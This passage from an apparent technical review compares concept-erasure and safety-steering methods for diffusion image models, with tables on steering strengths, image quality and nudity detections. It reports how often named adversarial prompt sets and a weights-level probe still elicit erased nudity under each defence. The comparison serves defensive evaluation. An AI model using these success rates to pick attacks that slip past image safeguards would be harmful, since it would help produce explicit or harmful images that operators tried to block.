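| 2.5 | 16.08 | 21.06 | 13 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 20.11 | 28.65 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 36.54 | 51.05 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 21 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the default strength of 2 is at the edge of the safe range. Raising it to 2.5 increases FID by 3 points with the gate and by almost 8 without it. One likely reason is that a strength above 2 lengthens activations. For example, with a steering vector of $(1,0)$, a strength of 4 turns the activation $(3,4)$ into $(-9,4)$, which is almost twice as long.

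That can't be the full explanation, because the same arithmetic applies to SDXL and SANA, where FID stayed within 0.3 of the unmodified model's value throughout the sweep. Perhaps everyday pictures have very small components along the nudity vector in those models, so even a large multiplier changes little. The vectors also differ, since only Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a separate one for each step.

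The flat FID shows only that everyday pictures stayed about as realistic as before, because its reference isn't the unmodified models' own images.

Without the gate, raising the strength eventually brings the concept back. On SANA, detections fall to 9 and then climb to 21 at strength 4, about as many as at strength 1. The cause is probably the sign reversals that clipping prevents. For example, a patch with a component of −1 along the nudity vector ends up at +1 at strength 2 and +3 at strength 4. The gated version shows no rebound on either model.

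Wu and colleagues varied the same multiplier for RASteer from 1.5 to 4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the gate on. They used a CLIP classifier to measure how often the suppressed and retained concepts were still recognisable.

| Measure | $\beta=1.5$ | $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed character recognised | 29.5% | 7.9% |
| Retained characters recognised | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Suppressed style recognised | 38.2% | 1.7% |
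| Retained styles recognised | 99.0% | 93.3% |

For styles, raising the strength improves removal by 36.5 points but lowers recognition of the other painters by 5.7. For characters, recognition of the others hardly drops. The retained pictures still change in ways the classifier doesn't detect, since their FID rises with strength, as do FID and perceptual distance on COCO captions.

Nudity detections don't follow this pattern. RASteer's detections on I2P fell from 13 at a strength of 2 to 4 at a strength of 3, then rose to 16 at a strength of 4. These counts are small, and one picture can produce several detections, but a fourfold rise is probably more than chance. The explanation for SANA's rebound doesn't apply here, because RASteer has a gate. CASteer's pictures on the same model had deteriorated badly by a strength of 4. If RASteer's did too, NudeNet may be detecting body parts that a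 person would not see in the distorted images. Otherwise, the stronger steering does produce more nudity. Someone would need to look at the 16 detections to tell which explanation is right.

### Does one default suffice?

Gaintseva and colleagues state that a strength of 2 is optimal in all their erasure tests, though users can still tune it. Their sweep supports that value for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and, with the gate, for SANA. But on SDXL, a strength of 2.5 with the gate cut detections from 26 to 13 and left FID unchanged. The geometric argument for a reflection is a good reason to start at 2, but it doesn't prove that 2 gives the best pictures.

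Wu and colleagues go further and write that RASteer "needs no per-concept tuning", because its default keeps recognition of the retained concepts above 98 per cent. That figure measures only preservation, and removal varied widely between concepts. With the same default of 2, the classifier still recognised Rembrandt's style in 2.9 per cent of images after its removal, Van Gogh's in 32.9 per cent and Picasso's in 36.7 per cent. Side effects also depended on the target. Pictures in Van Gogh's style moved much further from the originals when Rembrandt's style was removed (an FID of 184) than when Picasso's was (85).

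The default may also sit at different points on the curves for characters and styles. In the main tests, at a strength of 2, recognition was 10.8 per cent for Snoopy and 32.9 per cent for Van Gogh. If the sweep used the same two targets, recognition of the character had completed most of its fall from 29.5 to 7.9 per cent at that strength, while recognition of the style had only begun its fall from 38.2 to 1.7 per cent. A publisher that had to keep Van Gogh's style out of its images would want a higher value and might accept some damage to other painters' styles. "No tuning" fairly describes how the researchers ran their experiments, but an operator who needs a particular level of removal may still have to adjust the strength.

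CASteer seems less sensitive to some of its other settings. Gaintseva and colleagues computed the Snoopy vector three times for each number of prompt pairs, using non-overlapping sets of prompts. With 50 or more pairs, removal and side effects were about the same whichever prompts they used.

The choice of layers matters more. Wu and colleagues divided the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into low, middle and high groups. Steering only the middle or only the high group left the target recognisable in over 96 per cent of images, while steering only the low group worked almost as well as steering every layer. Steering the low and middle groups together removed the target as well as steering every layer did, and changed the retained characters less, with an FID of 61.7 instead of 70.8. They still steer every layer by default, to avoid having to find the right subset for each architecture.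 That seems sensible, though it gives up some quality.

For other methods, researchers don't claim a universal default. Kim and Ghadiyaram use a strength of −0.5 on I2P and −0.7 on adversarial prompts, and their examples on FLUX range from −0.1 to −0.35. A benchmark separates ordinary from adversarial prompts, but a live service receives both through the same text box, so its operator can't know which strength to apply. The operator would have to use −0.7 for everyone or accept weaker protection against attacks. Kim and Ghadiyaram also vary the size of the sparse autoencoder, using 3,072 features for nudity and 49,152 for styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 32,768 for styles on SDXL-Turbo. They chose these sizes partly by testing them on the tasks themselves.

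SAeUron's multipliers have the widest range, from −1 to −30 for objects. Part of this spread may arise because its formula also multiplies by the feature's average activation. With an average of 2, a multiplier of −1 subtracts three times the feature's contribution. A feature with an average of 0.1 would need a multiplier of −20 for the same effect.

SAeUron's results also differ sharply between models. When Xiahou and colleagues ran it on four concepts, it removed them from 97.4 per cent of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but image quality was very poor, with an average FID of 267. On SDXL it removed them from 42.1 per cent, with an FID of 47. A multiplier too strong for one model and too weak for the other would produce this pattern, but differences between the autoencoders could too. Only a sweep on each model would distinguish between the two explanations.

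### What adaptive rules leave to choose

Several methods compute part of their strength from the prompt or the picture. This reduces the tuning, but some numbers always remain.

| Method | What the rule adapts to | What the operator still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| CASteer | How much of the concept each patch contains | Multiplier, prompt pairs, layers |
| RASteer | Overlap with retained concepts at each layer and step | Multiplier, list of retained concepts, layers |
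| TraSCE | Gap between two predictions at each step | Strength, bandwidth, wording of the negative prompt |
| SHIFT | Estimated probability that the concept is present | Basic strength, upper limit, training prompts |
| SAFREE | Distance between the prompt and the concept | Phrases for the concept, selection threshold, scale of the step count |
| Concept Steerers | Nothing | Strength, size of the autoencoder |

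A rule helps more when it captures more of the variation. CASteer's dot product captures a lot of it, as the comparison with constant subtraction shows, so the multiplier only has to suit the concept and the model. A constant would have to suit every patch, layer and step at once.

SAFREE's step count varies little with the prompt, staying between 5 and 7.3. Changing the 10 in its formula to 40 would raise that range to between 20 and 29, so the constant affects the step count far more than the prompt does.

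RASteer's overlap rule falls between these two. It sets a separate removal fraction for every layer and step, which nobody could do by hand. But someone still had to choose the rule's form, and an operator who followed it would never see that full removal made Van Gogh's style much less recognisable. The rule also doesn't set the multiplier, so the results still change a lot when the multiplier is swept from 1.5 to 4.

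An adaptive rule can also have a threshold that is easy to overlook. CASteer's gate opens at a dot product of zero, a natural default that needs no tuning, but at this setting the gate for Sonic opened on most of Snoopy's activations. A higher threshold would leave more of Snoopy's activations unchanged but miss more of Sonic's, so the default still makes a tradeoff.

### Settings in weight editing

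Weight editing also has settings that someone has to choose before the edit. ESD needs a value for $\eta$ and a choice of which layers to train. UCE needs a destination for each concept, a list of concepts to preserve and two weights, and RECE also needs a number of rounds. These choices aren't visible in the finished model, so weight editing can look simpler than it is.

Receler trains small eraser modules inside the model. Gaintseva and colleagues report results for two values of its regularisation weight on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A weight of 0.1 lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 78.5 to 45.7 and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse by an FID of 143.5. With a weight of 1.0, Snoopy's score was 49.1 and the FID for Mickey fell to 105.9. The FID for Pikachu fell most, from 121.9 to 62.8. Like a steering strength, the weight trades suppression of the target against preservation of other concepts,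 but each new value requires retraining.

Concept Acupuncturist has the best-documented settings. Its suppression factor multiplies the most relevant feature of the sparse autoencoder, and related features get a smaller multiple in proportion to their scores. With a factor of −8, for instance, a feature that scores a quarter as high as the top one gets −2. Xiahou and colleagues chose this factor and the weight of the loss's preservation term by experiment on SDXL-Turbo:

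| Concept | Suppression factor | Preservation weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | −8 | 0.2 |
| Van Gogh's style | −7 | 0.2 |
| Church | −9 | 1.8 |
| Parachute | −5 | 2.0 |

The factor behaves much like an inference-time strength. Larger magnitudes generally removed more of the concept and tended to raise FID. For Van Gogh's style, too strong a factor could distort the whole picture, so Xiahou and colleagues recommend −5 or −6, which is milder than the value they used in their own tests. Strong suppression of nudity sometimes removed the person altogether, and they suggest a milder factor for that too.

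The preservation weight is harder to interpret. It varies tenfold between concepts, and the paper reports that small values remove too little while very large ones edit too much. The loss function implies the opposite, because a larger weight should keep the block closer to its original behaviour and weaken the removal. The sweep of this weight also held the factor at −5, a value kept only for the parachute. Because the two settings have opposing effects, the best weight at −5 may not be the best at −8 or −9.

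The number of denoising steps can also change the result of an edit. Xiahou and colleagues trained each edit on one-step generation, then tested it with one and four steps. Nudity disappeared from 94.16 per cent of images with one step and 97.60 per cent with four. For Van Gogh's style, the rate fell from 95.92 to 62.48 per cent. Part of that drop arises because the unmodified model already failed to show the style in 57.68 per cent of one-step images, against 7.68 per cent of four-step images. The four-step result is therefore more informative, and it leaves the style in over a third of the images. An operator who tuned this style edit with one step and then served four-step images would get much weaker suppression than expected.

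Jain and colleagues chose TraSCE's settings using prompts that they then left out of the evaluation. Xiahou and colleagues appear to have chosen theirs using the same benchmark prompts as in their final results, but with one image per prompt for tuning and five for the final results. Tuning on the test prompts favours settings that happen to do well on them, so Xiahou and colleagues' removal rates would probably be somewhat lower on new prompts.

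## Benchmark comparisons with weight editing

Comparisons usually test each method at a single setting, and most published tables come from a team that includes its own method, which tends to rank first. Gaintseva and colleagues report that CASteer outperforms the best earlier techniques, and Wu and colleagues report that RASteer outperforms CASteer. Because prompts, detectors and FID references differ between papers, each ranking here compares only methods from the same table, and the text names the team that produced the table.

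### Objects and the effect of a preservation list

Jain and colleagues, who proposed TraSCE, suppressed ten ImageNet classes one at a time, including churches, golf balls and parachutes. They prompted the model for an image of each class and counted how often a standard image classifier recognised it. The table gives average percentages across the ten classes.

| Method | Type | Erased class recognised | Other nine classes recognised |
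|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ESD-u | Fine-tuning | 12.6 | 63.2 |
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 2.6 | 79.8 |
| RECE | Closed-form edit | 0.3 | 78.5 |
| Negative prompt | Inference-time | 19.4 | 56.9 |
| TraSCE | Inference-time | 0.06 | 55.8 |

TraSCE removes the objects most completely, but it leads RECE by only a quarter of a percentage point and loses more than 22 points in recognition of the other classes. RECE is clearly the better method for this task. Nearly all of the damage comes from negative prompting, which lowers recognition of the other classes to 56.9 per cent, and TraSCE's two additions lower it by only another point.

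The guidance formula suggests a reason. Suppose that every prompt for a single object contributes a shared direction $m$ (a centred object in a plain photograph, say) plus something specific. The prompt's direction is then $m+p$ and the negative prompt's is $m+n$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the three rules add the following to the unconditional prediction:

$$\text{ordinary: } 7.5m+7.5p,\qquad \text{negative prompt: } m+7.5p-6.5n,\qquad \text{repaired rule: } 7.5p-7.5n .$$

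Negative prompting cancels most of what the two prompts have in common, and TraSCE's repaired rule cancels all of it. Jain and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the two drops in the table. It would also explain why a negative prompt about nudity barely harms everyday COCO pictures, since "naked" has less in common with a caption about a kitchen than "gas pump" has with "golf ball".

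UCE and RECE avoid the problem because their formula includes a list of concepts to preserve. Jain and colleagues attribute TraSCE's weaker preservation to the lack of such a list. Two other results support this explanation and suggest that the list matters more than whether a method edits the weights. ESD edits the weights without a preservation list, and its score for the other classes is much closer to TraSCE's than to UCE's. RASteer uses a list but doesn't edit the weights. When Wu and colleagues removed the list while suppressing Snoopy, the FID of their Mickey Mouse pictures rose from 82 to 171.

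Listing the concepts to preserve has limits too. If the list contained the nine other classes, as it probably did, the test measured how well the formula preserved the classes it was constrained to preserve. The operator of a general service can't list everything that users will ask for, and unlisted objects could be degraded more. Stronger erasure can also degrade listed concepts. For garbage trucks, recognition fell from 14.8 per cent with UCE to zero with RECE, but recognition of the other classes also fell, from 78.7 to 65.4 per cent.

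Some pictures in the TraSCE paper suggest the opposite. With "koala" suppressed, TraSCE left a sloth in a bow tie almost unchanged, while Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE distorted it. The results were similar for the moon with "Sun" suppressed. But these are only two examples, and neither includes a weight edit for comparison, so the ten-class test is stronger evidence.

### Characters and painters

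The inference-time method performs better on cartoon characters. Wu and colleagues, who propose RASteer, suppressed Snoopy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked the effect on three other characters. The first three columns of results give the percentage of images in which a CLIP-based classifier recognised the character. The last two give FID against the unmodified model's images.

| Method | Snoopy | Mickey | SpongeBob | SpongeBob FID | Pikachu FID |
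|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0 | 0 |
| UCE | 82.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 87 | 58 |
| MACE | 62.9 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 104 | 76 |
| RECE | 46.2 | 99.6 | 89.6 | 123 | 49 |
| ESD-u | 32.1 | 83.3 | 58.8 | 277 | 214 |
| SAeUron | 72.5 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 110 | 78 |
| RASteer | 10.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 84 | 46 |

UCE preserves Mickey well, but that is easy for a method that leaves Snoopy recognisable in more than four images out of five. ESD-u removes Snoopy but preserves Mickey poorly. RASteer does well at both removal and preservation. Its pictures of Mickey have an FID of 82 (lower is better), compared with 93 for UCE, 130 for MACE and 180 for CASteer.

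RASteer still outperforms RECE when more concepts are suppressed at once. With Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob all suppressed, RASteer left them recognisable in 13.3, 34.2 and 5.4 per cent of images respectively, compared with 42.9, 50.4 and 15.8 per cent for RECE. Both methods kept Pikachu, which was not a target, recognisable in over 99 per cent of images. However, a company that wanted Mickey removed would be unlikely to accept a method that left him recognisable in a third of images.

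The comparison may not have given every method the same help. RASteer's list included the retained characters, but Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods with their default settings, which may not have included those characters in UCE's or RECE's preservation lists. Part of RASteer's lead over CASteer comes from something other than the list. Without its list, RASteer should reduce to plain activation steering, yet that version left Snoopy recognisable in 25.4 per cent of images, compared with at least 35.0 per cent for CASteer's own code.

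Painters give a more mixed picture. The next table, also from Wu and colleagues, covers the removal of Picasso and of Rembrandt.

| Painter removed | Measure | UCE | RECE | RASteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | Picasso recognised | 53.8% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Picasso | Van Gogh FID | 68 | 53 | 85 |
| Picasso | Rembrandt FID | 55 | 62 | 53 |
| Rembrandt | Rembrandt recognised | 37.1% | 22.5% | 2.9% |
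| Rembrandt | Picasso FID | 41 | 72 | 117 |
| Rembrandt | Hokusai FID | 92 | 95 | 87 |

RECE and RASteer perform about equally when removing Picasso's style. When removing Rembrandt's, RASteer removes far more of the style than RECE but also damages Picasso's style far more, even though Picasso is on its list. A different steering strength might close either gap. When the target was Van Gogh, the style remained recognisable in 32.9 per cent of images with RASteer and 73.3 per cent with UCE. Pictures in Rembrandt's style changed more with RASteer than with UCE (an FID of 101 against 66), while pictures in Picasso's style changed slightly less (79 against 88).

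Jain and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge styles and found the same pattern of stronger removal and weaker preservation by the inference-time methods. After suppression, GPT-4o still recognised Van Gogh's style in 41.17 per cent of images from TraSCE, 47.36 per cent from negative prompting, 52.63 per cent from SAFREE, 75 per cent from RECE and 80 per cent from UCE. The first three percentages apparently correspond to 7 of 17, 9 of 19 and 10 of 19 images, which are too few to rank those inference-time methods. Together, the three left the style in 26 of 55 images, while the two closed-form edits left it in about 31 of 40, which is a more convincing difference. GPT-4o recognised other painters 78 to 85 per cent of the time for the inference-time methods and 91 to 92 per cent for the edits.

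The style of the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan was recognisable in 70 per cent of the unmodified model's images. This fell to 55 per cent with UCE, 30 per cent with RECE, and 10 per cent with either TraSCE or SAFREE. Recognition of the other artists' styles stayed between 64 and 70 per cent for all four methods, so stronger removal did not visibly harm them. However, GPT-4o recognised those styles in only 67 per cent of the unmodified model's images, which makes any damage harder to detect.

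### Nudity and other harms on ordinary prompts

Wu and colleagues also counted exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts. Their totals include feet, bellies and armpits, but the middle column below counts only breasts, genitals and buttocks, for both sexes. FID measures drift from the unmodified model on COCO captions.

| Method | All detections | Breasts, genitals, buttocks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
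| Unmodified model | 612 | 286 | – |
| SAeUron | 372 | 154 | 17.5 |
| UCE | 130 | 63 | 72.0 |
| MACE | 100 | 28 | 27.3 |
| RECE | 83 | 22 | 17.4 |
| CASteer | 24 | 18 | 17.8 |
| RASteer | 13 | 10 | 17.5 |

In the published totals, RASteer leaves about a sixth as many detections as RECE. If feet, bellies and armpits are excluded, RASteer leaves a little under half as many, and CASteer's lead over RECE shrinks to four detections. Steering still does better, but much of its apparent advantage comes from covering bellies and armpits, which an operator may not care about. SAeUron also acts on activations, but it does worse than every weight edit in the table.

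Negative prompting does surprisingly well on the same prompts. Jain and colleagues found explicit content in 17.8 per cent of the images the unmodified model generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. A negative prompt reduced this to 0.74 per cent, compared with 1.51 per cent for MACE, 1.45 for SAFREE, 0.72 for RECE and 0.45 for TraSCE. The difference between the negative prompt and RECE is a single image. An operator who worries only about accidental nudity therefore gains little from anything more elaborate than a well-worded negative prompt.

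Broader harms are much harder to suppress, and the closed-form edits do poorly on them. Kil and colleagues compared their region-by-region guidance method, EBSG, with other methods on the 60 I2P prompts with the highest toxicity scores in each of seven categories. A vision-language model judged each image, and a safe image had to stay relevant to the category, so incoherent images didn't count. On average, 35.0 per cent of the unmodified model's images were safe by this standard, compared with 33.8 per cent for UCE, 37.6 for RECE, 54.5 for SAFREE and 73.6 for EBSG.

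UCE had no measurable effect, while RECE helped with violence (65.0 per cent safe, up from 36.7) but barely helped with hate or harassment. When one model was set to suppress all seven categories together, EBSG stayed at 73.1 per cent, while SAFREE fell to 41.9 and RECE to 29.1, below the unmodified model. EBSG's advantage comes partly from the preparation it needs for each harm, and Kil and colleagues also tuned its strength separately for each one, between 7.5 and 30.

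### Adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Adversarial prompts reverse some of these rankings. Jain and colleagues tested TraSCE and many competing methods on fixed, public sets of prompts meant to elicit nudity. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, followed by FID and CLIP score on COCO captions. AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the model to resist adversarial prompts.

| Method | Type | Ring-A-Bell K16 | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnLearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
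|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 93.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.71 | 0.304 |
| Negative prompt | Inference-time | 34.7 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 18.33 | 0.301 |
| SAFREE | Inference-time | 55.8 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 19.32 | 0.301 |
| TraSCE | Inference-time | 2.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 17.41 | 0.299 |
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 12.6 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 17.99 | 0.302 |
| RECE | Closed-form edit | 5.3 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 5.6 | 17.74 | 0.302 |
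| Receler | Fine-tuning | 2.1 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 17.13 | 0.301 |
| MACE | Fine-tuning and closed-form edit | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 16.80 | 0.287 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.77 | 0.286 |

TraSCE performs best of the inference-time methods on all four sets, and it also beats RECE on three of them. SAFREE does worse than a plain negative prompt on three of the four sets, and its FID is the highest in the table.

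The best weight edits are even safer. AdvUnlearn lets nothing through. MACE lets through 5 of the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 166 for TraSCE, and also has a lower FID. MACE is clearly the better choice of the two for an operator who cares most about that kind of attack.

The CLIP score falls by 0.017 for MACE and 0.018 for AdvUnlearn, but only by 0.005 for TraSCE. MACE's pictures look as realistic as the original model's but match their captions less well, a difference that FID alone would not show. Among the methods that keep the CLIP score near the original, Receler comes closest to TraSCE's results. The two tie on K16, while Receler is better on MMA-Diffusion and TraSCE is better on P4D and UnLearnDiffAtk. Receler does not need a gradient step for every image.

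It is unclear why MMA-Diffusion in particular resists TraSCE. Its prompts may produce nudity while keeping a wider gap between the two predictions, which would leave TraSCE's gate mostly shut. Jain and colleagues measured the gap only on Ring-A-Bell's K16 prompts, so measuring it on MMA-Diffusion prompts would test this explanation.

Small differences in the table mean little. The P4D percentages are consistent with a set of 151 prompts for TraSCE but 147 for UCE, RECE, MACE and SAFREE, so the teams may not have used the same prompts. At those set sizes, MACE's 2.7% is four images and TraSCE's 4.0% is six.

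The ranking changes again on the Ring-A-Bell violence prompts, where the attack success rate was 86.0 per cent for ESD, 89.2 for RECE, 89.8 for UCE and 50.0 for TraSCE. Only the Max preset of Safe Latent Diffusion did better, at 40.4, but with much worse image quality. The detector is noisy, but the gap of almost 40 points between TraSCE and the closed-form edits is probably real. It also agrees with Kil and colleagues' results for broad harms, which used different prompts and a different judge. Neither team tested MACE or AdvUnlearn on violence, so the strongest weight-editing methods might still suppress it.

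### Pictures that no longer show a person

An attack success rate treats a clothed person and an empty room as equally good results. Kil and colleagues separate the two. For nudity, their judge labels an image as not relevant when it contains no human figure, and as safe when it contains a person without fully explicit content. (Partly revealing pictures count as safe.)

This lowers RECE's ranking. On 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, it produced no explicit images, a perfect result by the usual measure, but 45.6 per cent of its images no longer contained a person, so only 54.4 per cent counted as safe. EBSG left 2.5 per cent explicit and 1.3 per cent without a person, so 96.2 per cent counted as safe. SAFREE reached 83.5 per cent and ESD 78.5. On P4D, RECE again had the fewest explicit images (1.3 per cent against EBSG's 2.6), but 28.5 per cent of its images no longer contained a person.

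EBSG's first place depends on what the operator wants. If the operator only needs to block explicit images, RECE is as good or slightly better on three of the four sets, and EBSG takes over five times as long per image as the unguarded model. If users expect a usable picture, EBSG is much better. Many adversarial prompts are gibberish that doesn't intelligibly ask for a person, but this can't fully explain why some images lack one, because other methods drew a person from the same prompts far more often.

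The rubric could also raise or lower the scores of TraSCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that, on nonsensical prompts, TraSCE prioritises removing the concept over producing a coherent image, whereas UCE, RECE and SAFREE can produce more natural images that still contain nudity. Kil and colleagues' main nudity table doesn't include TraSCE, MACE or AdvUnlearn, so it doesn't show whether EBSG outperforms them.

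### FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3

The older weight edits are much less effective on newer architectures. Jain and colleagues compared TraSCE with several weight edits on FLUX.1-dev by counting nudity detections on the I2P prompts. One of these edits, EraseAnything, was designed for this family of models. The middle column includes only detections of body parts that the paper lists separately for women and men, and excludes the category common to both.

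| Method | All detections | Female and male categories | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 605 | 199 | 20.41 | 30.87 |
| ESD | 506 | 145 + 32 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| MACE | 256 | 55 + 28 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 48 + 22 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
| UCE | 173 | 39 + 12 | 30.71 | 24.56 |
| TraSCE | 10 | 4 + 6 | 21.41 | 30.91 |

TraSCE removes far more of the target content than the other methods and has the best FID and CLIP score of any method that changes the output. Even in the narrower count, it leaves 10 detections, compared with 51 for UCE. MACE, which performs strongly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, still leaves more than 40 per cent of the original detections on FLUX. FLUX's joint attention layers probably explain much of this, since the older edits target separate cross-attention matrices. TraSCE needs only the model's predictions, which every diffusion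 model provides.

TraSCE lowered the success rate of adversarial prompts on FLUX.1-dev from 82.1 to 7.4 per cent for the long Ring-A-Bell prompts, from 49.0 to 2.7 for P4D and from 11.8 to 0.8 for MMA-Diffusion. The unmodified model's low rate on MMA-Diffusion suggests that prompts written for an older model often fail on a newer one. Jain and colleagues did not test weight editing on these prompt sets, so their results don't show whether TraSCE also outperforms it there.

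The closed-form edits do better on Stable Diffusion 3. Kil and colleagues report that the average share of safe images across the seven I2P categories rose from 41.2 per cent to 48.6 with UCE, 51.0 with RECE, 47.9 with SAFREE and 65.0 with EBSG. On metaphorical prompts, which describe harmful scenes indirectly, the share was 26.0 per cent for the unmodified model, 30.5 for UCE, 37.8 for RECE, 32.8 for SAFREE and 51.0 for EBSG. RECE scored higher than SAFREE on both sets, the reverse of their order on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

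### SDXL-Turbo

In the one detailed comparison on a distilled model, weight editing did better than suppression during generation. Xiahou and colleagues tested their weight edit, Concept Acupuncturist, on SDXL-Turbo with four steps. Their main measure is the forgetting rate, the percentage of images in which a trained classifier no longer finds the concept. They also report CLIP accuracy, which is lower when fewer images match the concept. ConceptPrune, another weight edit, sets neurons linked to the concept to zero.

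| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Average forgetting | CLIP accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 11.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 95.1 | – |
| ESD | 25.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 82.8 | 28.2 | 87.2 | 37.5 |
| UCE | 30.6 | 52.6 | 7.2 | 36.4 | 31.7 | 83.9 | 25.0 |
| ConceptPrune | 71.2 | 66.1 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 45.0 | 62.0 | 37.4 |
| SAeUron | 24.8 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 22.9 | 70.7 | 27.8 |
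| Concept Acupuncturist | 97.6 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 46.0 | 69.1 | 49.5 | 30.5 |

Concept Acupuncturist's average is more than twice UCE's and three times SAeUron's, though its FID is slightly higher. Its lead is largest for nudity and churches. ConceptPrune is slightly better for Van Gogh's style, and ESD has by far the highest rate for parachutes. However, any image in which the classifier finds no parachute counts as a success, even if the image is ruined, and Xiahou and colleagues found that ESD's parachute images were dense, abstract and cartoon-like.

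UCE has the higher forgetting rate, but SAeUron has the better CLIP accuracy. The two measures differ widely for churches. The classifier still found a church in 80 per cent of SAeUron's images, while CLIP matched only 49.6 per cent to the concept. Many of those images may show a building that has lost some of its church-like features. By both measures, SAeUron left much more of the concept in its images than Concept Acupuncturist did.

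SAeUron is the only inference-time method in this forgetting test, so its results can't represent TraSCE, SAFREE, CASteer and RASteer. It is the weakest of the steering methods in Wu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a stronger competitor might have narrowed the gap. The fairest reading is that a weight edit built for SDXL-Turbo works well on that model, while edits built for 50-step models transfer badly. ESD, for example, hardly changes one-step images, with a forgetting rate of 17.2 per cent against 17.8 for the unmodified model.

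Concept Acupuncturist keeps its advantage on the full SDXL model with 30 steps, where its average forgetting rate was 89.2 per cent. ConceptPrune reached 77.9 per cent but badly damaged the images (an FID of 197 against 43), while UCE reached 45.0 per cent and ESD 41.6 per cent. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Acupuncturist reached 95.4 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for ESD and 66.2 per cent for UCE.

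SAeUron, the inference-time method, does better with adversarial nudity prompts on SDXL-Turbo than with ordinary ones. Averaged over I2P, MMA-Diffusion and UnLearnDiffAtk, the attack success rate was 30.6 per cent for the unmodified model, 27.3 for ESD, 25.5 for UCE, 11.4 for SAeUron, 8.6 for Concept Acupuncturist and 2.8 for ConceptPrune. On MMA-Diffusion alone, SAeUron's rate was lower than Concept Acupuncturist's, at 11.5 per cent against 16.6. SAeUron removed little nudity in the main test, and different prompts and detectors probably account for some of the discrepancy.

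SAeUron is not robust to adversarial prompts for every concept. Attacks using prompts for parachutes succeeded 34.2 per cent of the time against SAeUron, compared with 29.2 per cent against the unmodified model and 5.8 per cent against UCE. For churches, the success rate was 35.2 per cent against SAeUron, 27.3 per cent against UCE, and 15.9 per cent against both ConceptPrune and Concept Acupuncturist.

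### What remains in the weights

A weight edit from October 2026 complicates the good results of earlier editors. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of pictures. Each pair consists of an image with the concept and an edited copy without it, such as a nude figure and the same figure clothed. If $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the first image and $z^{\text{ref}}$ the clean latent of the second, the training target is the noise that would lead from one to the other:

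$$\epsilon^{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of signal and noise at that step. The denoiser learns this target both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. A second loss keeps its predictions for the clothed copies close to the original model's.

The empty prompt matters most. Xiang and colleagues used a probe designed to recover the concept without any text. In the nudity test, it succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time on the unmodified model and about as often on the edited ones: 41.5 per cent for UCE and RECE, 43.2 for MACE and 44.9 for AdvUnlearn. VisualErase reduced the rate to zero. For Van Gogh's style, training only with the prompt left a rate of 66 per cent, and adding the empty prompt brought it to zero. Adding the second loss then lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, another case where most of the preservation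 came from explicit examples of what to keep.

VisualErase also kept the success rate of the six attacks that use prompts or text embeddings to 0.1 per cent or less for nudity. Its CLIP score on everyday captions stayed at the unmodified model's 26.6, while AdvUnlearn's fell to 24.1. VisualErase's FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5. This comes close to removing the trade-off in Jain and colleagues' table, where the safest edits followed prompts less well. However, some of the pictures look unnatural, with a blur in place of the body instead of clothing.

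The text-free probe needs access to the model's internals, so users of an online service can't run it. It matters for released weights, where MACE and AdvUnlearn break the link between text prompts and nudity but leave the model able to generate it. Xiang and colleagues tested no inference-time methods, so their results don't show whether VisualErase would beat TraSCE or EBSG for an online service.

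### Choosing by concept and model

For a known set of objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, RECE with a preservation list is the best-supported choice because negative prompting badly damages other objects. RASteer has an advantage for cartoon characters if someone can name the characters to keep. For painters, the choice depends on whether it matters more to remove the target's style or to preserve other painters' styles. Steering tends to remove more of the target's style, while the closed-form edits tend to preserve the others.

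The best method for suppressing nudity depends on whether the threat is accidental or adversarial. A negative prompt is enough for most accidental cases, and RASteer does better where even a few detections matter. Against adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the strongest fine-tuned edits beat every inference-time method in the same table, and VisualErase suggests that such edits need not make the model follow prompts less faithfully. For violence, hate and harassment, inference-time guidance works better than weight editing, although no method handles them reliably.

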